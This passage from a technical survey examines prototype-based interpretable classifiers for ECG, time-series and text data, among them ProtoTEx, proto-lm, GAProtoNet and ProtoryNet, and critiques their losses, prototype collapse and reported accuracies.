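On ten UEA datasets, PDFTime averaged 78.3% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for the next best method. On the 128 UCR datasets, the averages were 94.6% and 93.3%. The results for the other methods come from earlier publications, so differences in the experiments may have affected the comparison. The paper also counts PDFTime as the best method on 80 UCR datasets, but some entries in its table look misplaced. On the Plane dataset, for instance, SoftShape has 61.9%, although three methods with lower overall averages have 100%. Values in the wrong row would change the number of wins but not the averages.

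In an ablation of PDFTime on the UEA datasets, replacing the prototypes with an ordinary linear layer lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, to 75.4%. Replacing the convolutional part with a linear embedding lowered it more, to 68.6%. All PDFTime experiments used one fixed random seed, so it is hard to say how much of the gain from prototypes is due to chance.

Song and colleagues describe the link between the model's reasoning and the physical signal as "direct and lossless", but they concede in the appendix that feature extraction from the signal "remains implicit". The second description fits the model better, because a user can see how the similarities produce the class score but not what in the signal made an embedding similar to a prototype.

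### Heart recordings with few labels

Labelled medical data are scarce, and a prototype learned for one diagnosis may be useless for another. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) therefore first learns prototypes from unlabelled ECGs. In this stage, the model scores how similar each ECG is to each prototype, and it learns to give two ECGs from the same patient similar scores while keeping the scores of different patients apart. This may also reward features that identify a person but have nothing to do with disease.

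After the prototypes are learned, an algorithm uses the labels to assign a fixed number of prototypes to each diagnosis, choosing the assignment with the best overall fit. Projection then ties each prototype to a real training recording with that diagnosis, or to part of one. In tests on six ECG datasets, ProtoSSL did better than prototype models trained only with labels when as few as 256 labelled examples were available. With further training of the encoder, it also did better on the full datasets.

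In a human evaluation, participants judged ProtoSSL's prototypes and explanations more favourably than those of a model trained directly on labels. This evaluation is more informative than ProSeNet's because it includes a comparison, but favourable ratings do not show whether an explanation would help a doctor notice a wrong diagnosis. The ProtoSSL paper also cites earlier prototype networks for ECGs, brain-wave recordings (EEG) and audio.

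### Reading a displayed signal

Ming and Qu draw each prototype heartbeat as a bold line and lay similar test beats over it as faint lines. The model compares embeddings, but a reader looking at the overlay may judge similarity by the distance between the curves. Two beats that start at slightly different moments may look far apart and still have almost the same embedding. The embeddings may also differ when the curves nearly coincide, if the encoder is sensitive to a small detail that differs between them.

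Dynamic time warping stretches one curve until its peaks line up with those of another, which makes an overlay easier to read but can remove the evidence. Heartbeats are 0.6 seconds apart at 100 beats per minute and one second apart at 60. After stretching, the two recordings could look the same, although in the task of Gee and colleagues 100 is on the border of normal and 60 is on the border of severe bradycardia. The Libras drawings also hide timing, because they show the hand's movement as a path on a plane. The path is much easier to recognise than two separate curves, but it looks the same whether the hand moves fast or slowly, even though the network receives a different series in each case.

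Scaling causes a similar problem with height. Gee and colleagues rescaled their ECGs to a common average, spread and typical peak height before training, so their model cannot use the signal's original strength, which doctors use, for instance, as a sign of thickened heart muscle. If a display shows the original units, two signals that become identical after rescaling may look very different. If it shows the rescaled signals, a doctor may mistake a weak signal for a strong one. When each channel has its own vertical scale, slight noise in a nearly flat channel can look like a pattern.

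A coloured segment can include steps the model did not need or leave out steps it used. Małkus and colleagues tested ProtoTSNet on artificial series in which only the first 40 of 100 steps depended on the class. All predictions were correct, but one of the four prototypes included a large part of the irrelevant remainder, because a small piece of the informative part was enough to identify the class. A segment can also be too short, because the encoder's receptive field may extend beyond it. This problem is worst for encoders with a transformer, such as PDFTime's, where each position can draw on the whole series and a short coloured segment could therefore leave out much of what the model used.

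## Prototype layers on pretrained transformer encoders

ProSeNet's encoder is a small recurrent network trained together with the prototypes. A pretrained transformer has already learned from a large collection of unlabelled text, usually by predicting missing or upcoming words. Anyone who adds a prototype layer to a pretrained transformer has to decide which of its many vectors to compare with the prototypes, and whether to keep training the transformer.

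### Choosing a vector and training the encoder

A transformer produces one vector for every token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The simplest way to compare a text with prototypes is to use a single vector for the whole text, for example from SBERT, a transformer trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Das and colleagues compare whole sentences this way. Proto-Trex, by Friedrich and colleagues, has one version for whole sentences and another for small groups of word vectors. Xie and colleagues average the token vectors with learned weights. *GAProtoNet* (Wen, Tan and Weber, 2024) also uses one vector per text but replaces the fixed distance with a learned measure of relatedness.

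| Model | Encoder during training | Compared with the prototypes | Measure | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTEx | Tuned | Whole sentence | Squared distance, normalised | 20 |
| Proto-Trex | Frozen | Sentence vector or group of word vectors | Cosine similarity | 10 |
| proto-lm | Tuned | Weighted average of token vectors | Inverse distance | 100 to 1,400 |
| GAProtoNet | Fine-tuned | Text vector | Learned attention | 10 to 40 |

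Training with a frozen encoder takes little compute, because the embeddings stay fixed and only the prototypes and linear weights are learned. But the prototypes then depend on the distances between pretrained embeddings, and two reviews may be close because both mention sushi, not because they express the same opinion. Fine-tuning the encoder adapts the embeddings to the labels. This usually improves accuracy, but it can also erase the differences within a class that multiple prototypes are meant to represent.

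### ProtoTEx and the negative prototype

ProtoTEx decides whether a sentence from a news article contains propaganda. Das and colleagues used 21,230 sentences, of which 35% do. With $m$ prototypes and $n$ training sentences, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE} + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i \|\mathbf{p}_j-\mathbf{e}_i\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j\|\mathbf{e}_i-\mathbf{p}_j\|_2^2$$

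The last two terms are averaged versions of ProSeNet's evidence and clustering terms. A simple version of the model minimises all three terms together. The full version alternates between two phases. In one, only the prototypes change, each moving towards its nearest training sentence. In the other, the prototypes stay fixed while the encoder and linear layer learn from the cross-entropy and clustering terms, which moves the sentences towards the prototypes. Both phases go through the classes in turn, and a mask keeps prototypes from attracting sentences of the other class.

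The full version of ProtoTEx has 19 prototypes for propaganda and one negative prototype, which represents the general background. One is used for all harmless sentences because they have only the absence of propaganda in common. Without it, the model could recognise a harmless sentence only by its distance from the propaganda prototypes.

The table gives F1 scores for the propaganda class and averaged over both classes. The nearest-neighbour method uses the same BART encoder but compares a sentence with stored training sentences instead of prototypes.

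| Model | F1, propaganda | F1, average |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| BART-large | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Nearest neighbours with BART | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| ProtoTEx, simple version | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| ProtoTEx without normalised distances | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| ProtoTEx | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The full model performs as well as BART-large, while the simple version detects propaganda poorly. Since the simple version lacks both the alternating training and the negative prototype, the experiment does not show how much each contributes. Das and colleagues call the benefit of the negative prototype significant in their introduction but slight in their results.

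They also report that the nearest prototype to every harmless validation sentence is the negative one, while the nearest prototype to every propaganda sentence is one of the others. Taken literally, this means that assigning each validation sentence the class of its nearest prototype would classify them all correctly, which is hard to reconcile with an F1 score of 0.64. The analysis probably compared each sentence only with prototypes of its own class.

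ProtoTEx explains a prediction by showing one training sentence for each of the five most influential prototypes. Because it has only one negative prototype, at least four of the five must represent propaganda even when it labels a sentence harmless. The reader then has to infer the label from what the sentence does not resemble.

### Why prototypes collapse

Prototypes collapse when many of them end up next to the same few training examples. Das and colleagues measured this by retrieving the five nearest training sentences for each of their 20 prototypes. Without normalised distances, they retrieved 17 different sentences out of a possible 100.

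The loss does little to prevent the propaganda prototypes from duplicating one another. The evidence term is zero even if all 19 coincide with one training sentence. The clustering term requires only that every sentence be near some prototype, and a tuned encoder can achieve that by moving all propaganda sentences to the same point.

Nor does classification require different prototypes. Let $v_j$ be the difference between the two class weights of prototype $j$. Without normalisation, the gap between the logits is

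$$z_1 - z_2 = \sum_j v_j\|\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{p}_j\|_2^2 = V\|\mathbf{e}\|_2^2 - 2\,\mathbf{e}^\top\sum_j v_j\mathbf{p}_j + \sum_j v_j\|\mathbf{p}_j\|_2^2, \qquad V=\sum_j v_j$$

Setting this to zero gives the boundary between the classes, which is a sphere, or a flat plane if $V=0$, however many prototypes there are. Two well-placed prototypes can produce any such boundary, so making the other 18 differ does not lower the cross-entropy. ProSeNet's exponential similarity avoids this problem because each prototype affects only the region around it.

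ProtoTEx counters the collapse by normalising the distances. In the usual form of this operation, the model takes one sentence's distances $d_j$ to all prototypes, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\tilde d_j = \frac{d_j-\bar d}{s_d}$$

If all 19 propaganda prototypes coincided, every sentence would have 19 equal distances and one other, and normalisation would reduce these to one of two fixed patterns, depending on which is larger. The model would then give the same confidence to clear and borderline sentences with the same pattern, so with normalisation the cross-entropy favours prototypes in different places. The count of different sentences rose from 17 to 88 with normalisation, and almost all of the 88 belonged to a single prototype.

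Normalisation discards the absolute distances between a sentence and the prototypes. Distances of 4, 6 and 8 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do distances of 104, 106 and 108. A sentence unlike anything in the training data can therefore get the same prediction and the same displayed cases as a typical one.

Subtracting the mean also cancels the term $\|\mathbf{e}\|_2^2$, and dividing by a positive number cannot change which logit is larger. Because Das and colleagues also set the constant in the linear layer to zero, the decision boundary is always a plane. The BART-large baseline, a linear layer on a BART vector, has the same kind of boundary, so it is less surprising that the two models reach the same F1 score.

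### Proto-Trex on a frozen encoder

In Proto-Trex, training changes only the prototypes and the linear layer. This rules out a collapse of the embeddings, though the prototypes could still gather in one place. The loss has six terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE} + \lambda_1\mathrm{Clst} + \lambda_2\mathrm{Sep} + \lambda_3\mathrm{Distr} + \lambda_4\mathrm{Divers} + \lambda_5\|\mathbf{W}\|_1$$

Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between prototype $j$ and the best-matching part of text $i$, and let $P_i$ be the set of prototypes for that text's class. The middle four terms are then

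$$\mathrm{Clst} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_{j\in P_i} s_{ij} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Sep} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_{j\notin P_i} s_{ij}$$

$$\mathrm{Distr} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \max_i s_{ij} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Divers} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \max_{l\neq j}\,\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{p}_j,\mathbf{p}_l)$$

The clustering and separation terms work as in ProtoTSNet, and the distribution term serves the same purpose as ProSeNet's evidence term. The diversity term penalises each prototype for its similarity to the closest other prototype. The paper uses the minimum similarity in these terms instead of the maximum, which would pull a text towards the least similar prototype of its class. It also limits the linear weights to $\min(w,0)$, which would leave no positive weights, although its examples show weights such as 8.07. Both are presumably misprints.

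The word-level version compares a prototype with groups of $k$ word vectors. For $k = 4$, a text of 40 tokens contains 91,390 groups, so trying them all is impractical. A sliding window reduces this to 37 groups of neighbouring words. The window can also skip words to reach related words farther apart. Alternatively, an attention layer selects at most $2k$ words, here eight, and forms all 70 groups of four from them.

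On Yelp reviews, the window was more accurate than the more flexible attention layer with all three word-level encoders, by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points. The attention layer also tended to select punctuation and function words. Friedrich and colleagues cite Ethayarajh's finding that the embeddings of such words depend especially strongly on context. The embedding of a full stop may therefore carry a lot of information about its sentence, but readers learn nothing from seeing the full stop highlighted.

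The next table shows balanced accuracy in per cent before and after the researchers replaced a non-linear classifier with ten prototypes and a linear layer. They left out texts longer than 40 tokens.

| Encoder | Version | Yelp | Film reviews | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | Sentence | 94.9 → 93.6 | 84.6 → 80.1 | 84.4 → 73.2 |
| CLIP, text part | Sentence | 93.8 → 87.2 | 75.5 → 63.5 | 80.8 → 67.8 |
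| BERT | Word | 89.4 → 92.1 | 61.5 → 75.5 | 76.9 → 79.4 |
| GPT-2 | Word | 93.8 → 95.3 | 87.1 → 84.6 | 81.6 → 84.1 |
| DistilBERT | Word | 92.9 → 92.7 | 79.6 → 78.6 | 81.6 → 83.4 |

The word-level versions look better than the sentence-level ones, but only the sentence-level versions went through projection, which accounts for most of their losses. Without projection, SBERT with prototypes reached 83.1% on toxic comments, close to the original 84.4%.

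The gains for BERT are over a weak baseline, whose accuracy of 61.5% on two-class film reviews suggests that its encoder was also frozen. The results therefore show that ten prototypes can often replace a small non-linear classifier on fixed embeddings, not that they match a fully fine-tuned transformer.

### proto-lm and a thousand prototypes

Xie and colleagues train the encoder and the prototypes together. Their model, proto-lm, first scores each token vector $\mathbf{h}_t$ and turns the scores into weights:

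$$\nu_t = \mathbf{w}^\top\tanh(A\mathbf{h}_t+\mathbf{b}), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(\nu_t)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\nu_{t'})}, \qquad \mathbf{e}=\sum_t\alpha_t\mathbf{h}_t$$

The matrix $A$ and the vectors $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are learned. The display also uses the weights $\alpha_t$ to highlight words. Each class has the same number of prototypes, and a linear layer combines the similarities. In this layer, each prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others, as in ProtoTSNet.

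Besides cross-entropy, the loss has a cohesion and a separation term, each concerning $K$ prototypes per text. Cohesion is the average squared distance from a text to the $K$ farthest prototypes of its own class. Separation is the negative of the average squared distance to the $K$ nearest prototypes of other classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{coh} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\in F_K}\|\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{p}_j\|_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{sep} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\in N_K}\|\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{p}_j\|_2^2$$

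where $F_K$ and $N_K$ are these two sets of prototypes. Most other models pull on the nearest prototype of the correct class, and choosing the farthest has a drawback. Suppose a class has two texts, at 0 and 10 on a line, and two prototypes. With one prototype on each text, ProSeNet's clustering term is 0, its best value. But for $K=1$ the cohesion terms of the two texts add up to 200, because each text's farthest prototype is 10 away. With both prototypes at 5, the sum falls to 50, while the clustering term rises from 0 to 50. In general, for fixed embeddings and any $K$, cohesion is lowest when all prototypes of a class lie at the class mean. Taken alone, the term therefore favours collapse.

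Xie and colleagues present $K$ as the way to keep prototypes diverse, and their experiment shows that it must be small to do so. They trained models with 500 prototypes per class on two sentiment datasets and counted a prototype as unique if no other prototype had the same nearest training text. The share of unique prototypes was highest at $K=1$ and fell sharply as $K$ rose to 500, while accuracy increased slightly. The model can evidently classify well with many duplicates, so repetitive explanations can't be detected from accuracy alone.

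The next table compares proto-lm with ordinary fine-tuned versions of the same encoders. Each cell gives the proto-lm result first and the fine-tuned result second. Four of the tasks come from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. In SST-2 and IMDb, the model classifies the sentiment of film reviews. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence answers a question, and in MNLI and RTE, it decides whether one text follows from another.

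| Encoder | SST-2 | QNLI | MNLI | RTE | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 93.6 / 93.2 | 90.5 / 90.2 | 84.0 / 84.6 | 68.1 / 66.4 | 91.5 / 91.3 |
| BERT-large | 95.2 / 94.9 | 92.4 / 92.7 | 86.3 / 86.7 | 76.2 / 70.1 | 93.6 / 92.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 94.0 / 93.6 | 92.2 / 92.5 | 86.9 / 87.2 | 84.2 / 78.7 | 95.0 / 94.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 96.5 / 96.4 | 94.6 / 94.7 | 90.1 / 90.2 | 88.6 / 86.6 | 95.8 / 95.6 |
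| BART-large | 97.0 / 96.6 | 94.2 / 94.9 | 89.3 / 90.2 | 89.2 / 87.0 | not reported |

Most differences are below one point. The baseline figures come from earlier publications, while the proto-lm figures are the best from a search over its settings, so small gains mean little. The pattern by task is more informative. With prototypes, accuracy was higher on SST-2 for all five encoders but lower on MNLI for all five and on QNLI for four. A prototype that represents a whole text may suit sentiment better than the relation between two texts. On WNLI, another GLUE task, the BERT-based models reached 47.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

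In additional tests on biomedical texts, proto-lm did better than its baseline in one comparison and worse in three. Xie and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not reduce performance, but the results on sentiment tasks support this better than the results on the other tasks.

Accuracy rose with the number of prototypes up to about 1,000 and then levelled off. Xie and colleagues suspect this is connected to the size of the encoder's embeddings, since RoBERTa-large represents each text with 1,024 numbers. Geometry supports this, because distances to 1,025 points in general position determine an embedding of that size exactly, just as distances to three landmarks fix a position on a map. With about that many prototypes, the layer can pass on nearly everything in the embedding, in different coordinates. Much of the accuracy may therefore come from preserving the encoder's information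 rather than from finding representative cases. A sum of 1,000 contributions is also too long for a person to read.

### GAProtoNet and additive attention

Wen and colleagues reduce the number of prototypes to around 20 and use attention to combine them. Each of several attention heads $h$ transforms the text's embedding into a query $\mathbf{q}_h$ and each prototype into a key $\mathbf{k}_{hj}$. Their attention score is

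$$\alpha_{hj} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}_h^\top\mathbf{k}_{hj}}{d_k}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $d_k$ is the length of a key. A prototype is active if its score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The head divides the score of each active prototype by the sum over the active set $A_h$ and then averages their keys:

$$\gamma_{hj} = \frac{\alpha_{hj}}{\sum_{l\in A_h}\alpha_{hl}}, \qquad \mathbf{r}_h = \sum_{j\in A_h}\gamma_{hj}\mathbf{k}_{hj}$$

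The output layer receives the vectors $\mathbf{r}_h$ from all heads but not the text's own embedding, so all information has to pass through the prototypes. If the output layer is linear, with weights $\mathbf{w}_{ch}$ for class $c$, the logit is a sum over prototypes:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_h\sum_{j\in A_h}\gamma_{hj}\,u_{chj}, \qquad u_{chj}=\mathbf{w}_{ch}^\top\mathbf{k}_{hj}$$

In that case the decision is additive, and $u_{chj}$ is the same for every text. But Wen and colleagues do not specify the form of the output layer. Their black-box baselines use a network with two hidden layers there. If the prototype model did the same, the logit would no longer split into one contribution per prototype.

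Even with a linear layer, a prototype's share depends on which others are active. Suppose prototype A has an attention score of 0.9 and a weight of 2 for a class, while B has a score of 0.6 and a weight of −1. Their shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the weighted sum is 0.8. If a small change in wording lowers B's score to just below the threshold, A's share jumps to 1 and the sum to 2, even though the text is no more similar to A. If no prototype exceeds the threshold, the printed formula divides by zero.

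The explanation shows which prototypes each head activates but not the numbers $u_{chj}$, so a reader cannot tell what an active prototype contributes. In a published example, the model correctly labels a restaurant review positive and activates 11 of its 20 prototypes. One head activates four reviews about waiting, three of which are complaints. The explanation does not show whether these lowered the positive score, or by how much. Another head activates prototypes about service, which the review never mentions.

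The table compares accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Tweet has four classes, Yahoo ten and the others two.

| Model | Hotel | IMDb | Yelp | Tweet | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 98.97 | 96.38 | 98.18 | 81.63 | 75.46 |
| GAProtoNet with RoBERTa-large | 99.09 | 96.53 | 98.27 | 81.84 | 73.79 |
| GAProtoNet with DistilBERT | 97.94 | 92.79 | 97.40 | 75.43 | 71.40 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.90 | 92.39 | 93.07 | 75.28 | 70.32 |
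| ProSeNet | 92.17 | 86.69 | 92.58 | 73.24 | 68.17 |

GAProtoNet's lead over earlier prototype models depends heavily on the encoder, though Wen and colleagues attribute it to graph attention. With the small DistilBERT, GAProtoNet leads ProtoTEx by only 0.4 points on IMDb and 0.2 on Tweet, but by 4.3 on Yelp. On Yahoo, it trails the plain encoder by 1.7 points with both RoBERTa-large and XLNet. In *Language Model Meets Prototypes*, Wen (2025) nevertheless says any gap to the black-box models is within 0.3%.

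Accuracy was highest with 20 prototypes on all three datasets tested. With more than 20, both accuracy and the share of prototypes with different nearest texts fell. The diversity term may be partly responsible, because it rewards a large average distance between all pairs of prototypes. On a line from 0 to 10, four evenly spaced prototypes have an average distance of 5.6, while two at each end have an average of 6.7, so the term gives a better score to two pairs of duplicates. Even so, Wen reports that 90% to 95% of the prototypes were distinct for every number of prototypes from 10 to 40.

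### Current embedding models and prompted language models

The encoders in these four models date from 2018 to 2021, so the scores above are mainly of historical interest. Newer work uses embedding models such as BGE, GTE and E5, which are used mainly for search and text comparison. *Learning to Explain* tested them as encoders for a sentence-prototype classifier meant to imitate a large language model's classifications. When imitating Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier gave the same answer for 97.0% to 99.1% of hotel reviews, depending on the encoder. The newer encoders made little difference for encyclopaedia entries and consumer complaints, where the agreement rates with BGE, GTE, E5 and the older SBERT were within 0.4 points of one another.

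Across four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets, the prototype classifier gave the same label as the language model for an average of 89.6% of texts. For about one text in ten, the prototypes therefore explain a label that the language model did not give. Agreement does not measure whether the label is correct, so this result does not show which kind of model is more accurate.

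Nareti, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report in *ProtoSiTex* that their classifier, which matches parts of sentences, is more accurate than earlier prototype models and competitive with strong transformers and models based on large language models. They tested it on film reviews, tweets and hotel reviews. *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (2024) had already reported that its model, which matches short spans, was more accurate than all the baselines.

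To prevent collapse, Nareti and colleagues alternate between training the prototypes through clustering with the classifier fixed and training the classifier with the prototypes fixed, as ProtoTEx does. The route from prototype to label is less direct than in ProtoTEx because it includes attention and a three-layer network. For this reason, Nareti and colleagues call the model "semi-interpretable", a more cautious term than the "white-box" that Das and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues use.

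Collapse is still a research problem in 2026. *MD-ProTector* (2026), which detects machine-written text using several prototypes per class, separates what a class has in common from what distinguishes its prototypes. A class hub represents the shared direction, and each prototype's position depends on variation orthogonal to it. According to the paper, earlier methods with several prototypes left these two roles unclear.

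*Iterative Definition Refinement for Zero-Shot Classification via LLM-Based Semantic Prototype Optimization* (2026) uses written class definitions as prototypes instead of learned vectors, and a language model revises the definitions. The experiments cover 13 recent embedding models, including Qwen3-Embedding and bge-m3. These prototypes are readable from the start, but each describes a category rather than an earlier case.

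Comparisons with prompted language models suggest that trained classifiers on embeddings are still competitive when labelled examples exist. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), language models that classified without examples scored 5.6 points below embedding models that looked up the nearest labelled texts, partly because the language models had no access to labels. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) gave language models examples and found a smaller gap. These models came close to conventionally trained classifiers but usually did not beat them. This evidence is indirect for prototype layers, which keep only a few reference cases, whereas a nearest-neighbour search can use every labelled text.

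In the biomedical study, choosing examples that resemble the article in question helped, and a handful was enough. The resulting prompt looks much like a prototype explanation because it shows a new text beside a few similar labelled ones. But no weights connect the examples to the answer, so a reader cannot calculate how much each one contributed.

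## Comparing sentences and spans instead of whole texts

*Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) argues that whole-text prototypes explain less as texts get longer. Its example is a long restaurant review that complains about the wait, praises the food, complains again about a rude waiter and concludes that the meal was not worth the money. The nearest stored review will probably mention several things too, and a reader cannot tell which of them made the two similar. Ming, Qu and their co-authors avoided the problem by testing ProSeNet on reviews of fewer than 25 words.

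A single vector for a whole text can lose what its individual sentences say. Suppose a review's embedding is the average of its sentence embeddings, with one coordinate for food and one for service. Strong praise for the food at (2, 0) and a strong complaint about the service at (0, −2) average to (1, −1). Two sentences that each mildly praise the food and mildly criticize the service, both at (1, −1), have the same average, so no prototype could tell the two reviews apart. Real encoders are less crude, but they also have to fit the whole text into a vector of fixed length.

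Hong and colleagues give an extreme example from a ProSeNet they trained themselves. The model wrongly labels a review as positive when it warns readers about a garage that charged $800 and left the car in a worse state. The three prototypes in the explanation are reviews of a shop that never closes, a tiny Starbucks and a place that serves fried chicken, with similarities of 0.732, 0.718 and 0.715, and none of them mentions a car. The researchers chose the example because of the error, so it does not show how common such matches are.

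Smaller units are easier to compare by eye, but they lose context, and the model needs an extra step to combine many matches into one prediction. Proto-Trex compares units as small as groups of a few words. The models below compare sentences, parts of sentences or rows of an image.

### ProtoryNet and the trajectory of a review

ProtoryNet, the model that Hong and colleagues propose, splits a text at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. A pretrained encoder turns sentence $t$ into an embedding $\mathbf{e}_t$, and the prototype layer computes its similarity to each prototype:

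$$s_{tk} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{e}_t-\mathbf{p}_k\|_2}{10}\right)$$

The model keeps only the highest prototype similarity for each sentence and sets the rest to zero, so every sentence has one active prototype. Similarity falls slowly with distance, from 0.90 at a distance of 1 to 0.82 at 2. The next layer therefore receives much more information about which prototype is active than about how well it fits the sentence.

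That next layer is an LSTM, which processes the sentences' similarities in order. Fully connected layers turn its output into a prediction. Hong and colleagues call the sequence of active prototypes a trajectory. To plot it, they run each prototype through the trained model as if it were a one-sentence review and record the output, a sentiment score between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive).

The training objective includes clustering and diversity terms similar to ProSeNet's, and every ten epochs the procedure projects the prototypes onto training sentences.

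The table shows the trajectory of a review that the model correctly labels negative. Quotation marks indicate original wording.

| Sentence | Active prototype | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| "I used to LOVE this place" | "I love this place" | 0.972 |
| "But the service was TERRIBLE" | "Food was terrible" | 0.011 |
| A slow waitress put her finger in the food | The food came at last, but nobody asked for payment | 0.027 |
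| "I won't be coming back" | "I won't be going back" | 0.011 |

The scores start high and drop after the first sentence, so a reader can see where the review turns. The individual matches are less exact. The first omits the words "used to", which reverse the meaning, and the second replaces service with food. In another review, the sentence "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it" is favourable on balance but activates a prototype about taking one's money elsewhere, with a score of 0.028.

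### Why the contributions no longer add up

In ProSeNet, each prototype adds a definite amount to the logit. ProtoryNet instead computes

$$\mathbf{h}_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(\mathbf{s}_t, \mathbf{h}_{t-1}), \qquad \hat y = \phi(\mathbf{h}_T)$$

where $\mathbf{s}_t$ holds the similarities of sentence $t$ and $\phi$ stands for the fully connected layers. The effect of the first sentence depends on all the sentences after it, so it has no fixed share of the result. The score of 0.972 in the table is the model's output for that prototype alone, not the amount it contributed to this review.

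ProtoryNet also labels the garage review positive, although its three sentences score 0.005, 0.198 and 0.683, an average of 0.30. The LSTM may have given the most weight to the last sentence, "Unbelievable!", but the trajectory isn't enough to confirm this. The model matches that sentence to "but eh". "Unbelievable!" can express delight or outrage, and the encoder reads it without the context of the earlier sentences.

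Hong and colleagues also tried to predict the label from the sentiment scores without the LSTM. On Amazon reviews, comparing the average score with a threshold gave 55.9% accuracy, logistic regression on the scores gave 80.8%, and a decision tree gave 87.8%. The full model reached 91.8%. A reader who judges a review by its plotted scores therefore uses much less information than the model does.

The researchers conclude that the position of a sentiment in the text matters. But the LSTM receives the identity of each prototype, while the simpler models receive only its score. The regression and the tree also use at most ten sentences. The averaging result is doubtful too. It was 50.1% on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, although two thirds of these reviews have fewer than 25 words. For a one-sentence review, the average is almost the model's own output, so the low figure suggests a badly chosen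 threshold. Shuffling the sentences of each review would test the effect of order more directly.

### ProtoryNet's accuracy and pruning

The figures here come from the last version of Hong and colleagues' paper, revised in November 2023. Hong, Wang and Baek (2023) published the model in a journal under the title *ProtoryNet*. The table gives accuracy in per cent on six sets of reviews. In the tuned model, training also changes the sentence encoder. The last column shows how many of the tuned model's 200 prototypes remained after pruning without a loss of accuracy.

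| Reviews | DistilBERT | ProtoryNet, tuned | ProtoryNet, frozen encoder | ProSeNet | LSTM | Prototypes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 93.1 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 86.3 | 87.1 | 8 |
| Amazon | 94.0 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 14 |
| Yelp | 96.7 | 96.2 | 94.1 | 93.2 | 95.2 | 15 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 90.3 | 88.1 | 77.1 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 23 |
| Hotels | 97.6 | 96.1 | 94.9 | 93.0 | 94.9 | 7 |
| Steam (video games) | 95.5 | 92.4 | 87.6 | 83.4 | 86.4 | 17 |

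The tuned version scores 1.9 points lower than DistilBERT on average and beats ProSeNet on every dataset. But its encoder is a pretrained transformer with 256 million parameters, while ProSeNet uses a small LSTM, so the gain over ProSeNet may not come from comparing sentences. Freezing the encoder leaves only 68,000 parameters to train. This frozen version trails ProSeNet by almost ten points on Rotten Tomatoes and beats the plain LSTM on only two datasets, although Hong and colleagues write that both versions outperform ProSeNet and the LSTM.

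On Yelp test reviews of fewer than 25 words, the frozen version was 86.3% accurate, compared with 94.3% for ProSeNet. On longer Yelp reviews, the frozen version led by 94.9% to 93.1%. On Rotten Tomatoes, ProSeNet was five points more accurate even on the longer reviews. ProSeNet was also only 1.2 points less accurate on long Yelp reviews than on short ones. Readable matches are therefore a stronger reason to compare sentences than accuracy is.

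When each sentence was limited to one active prototype, the tuned model scored 0.2 to 1.5 points lower than when it passed all similarities on. The limit also makes pruning easy, because it only requires counting how often each prototype is active. On Amazon reviews, 92 of the 200 prototypes were never active. Removing those active for fewer than 0.5% of sentences left 14, and accuracy stayed at 91.8% after the researchers retrained the LSTM and the final layers. They suspect that the diversity term creates the surplus by pushing spare prototypes away from the sentences.

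A list of 14 sentences is short enough to read in full, but each sentence has to represent a wide variety of text. Even before pruning, the most active prototype in the Amazon model accounted for more than 40% of all sentences. Tuning makes this possible because it can move the embeddings of different sentences towards the same prototype.

### ProtoLens and spans of a few words

A single sentence can also contain both praise and complaint, as in "The visuals were stunning, but the plot was too predictable". *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* uses this example to introduce ProtoLens, which looks for a separate span of the text for each prototype. The figures below come from this 2024 preprint. Wei and Zhu (2025) presented the model at a conference under the title *ProtoLens*.

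A window of a few words first slides over the text, and the model computes the cosine similarity between each window's embedding and the prototype. Five words worked best on all datasets. A small network then summarises these similarities as a mixture of bell curves along the text, each with a centre $\mu$, a width $\sigma$ and a weight $\pi$. The weights follow a stick-breaking rule, the usual way to construct a Dirichlet process, which lets the data determine how many curves matter:

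$$\pi_m = \nu_m \prod_{l<m} (1-\nu_l)$$

The first curve gets a share $\nu_1$ of a stick of length 1, the second gets a share $\nu_2$ of what is left, and so on. Shares of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 give weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. If the first shares are large, the later curves have almost no influence.

The centre of a curve becomes the anchor of the span, and a mask gives the word at position $x$ the weight

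$$m(x) = \min\left(\max\left(\frac{R+\sigma-|\mu-x|}{R},\,0\right),\,1\right)$$

With an anchor at word 20, a width of 2 and $R=4$, words 18 to 22 have full weight, word 24 has half and word 26 has none. The encoder then embeds the masked text, and the model compares this embedding with the prototype.

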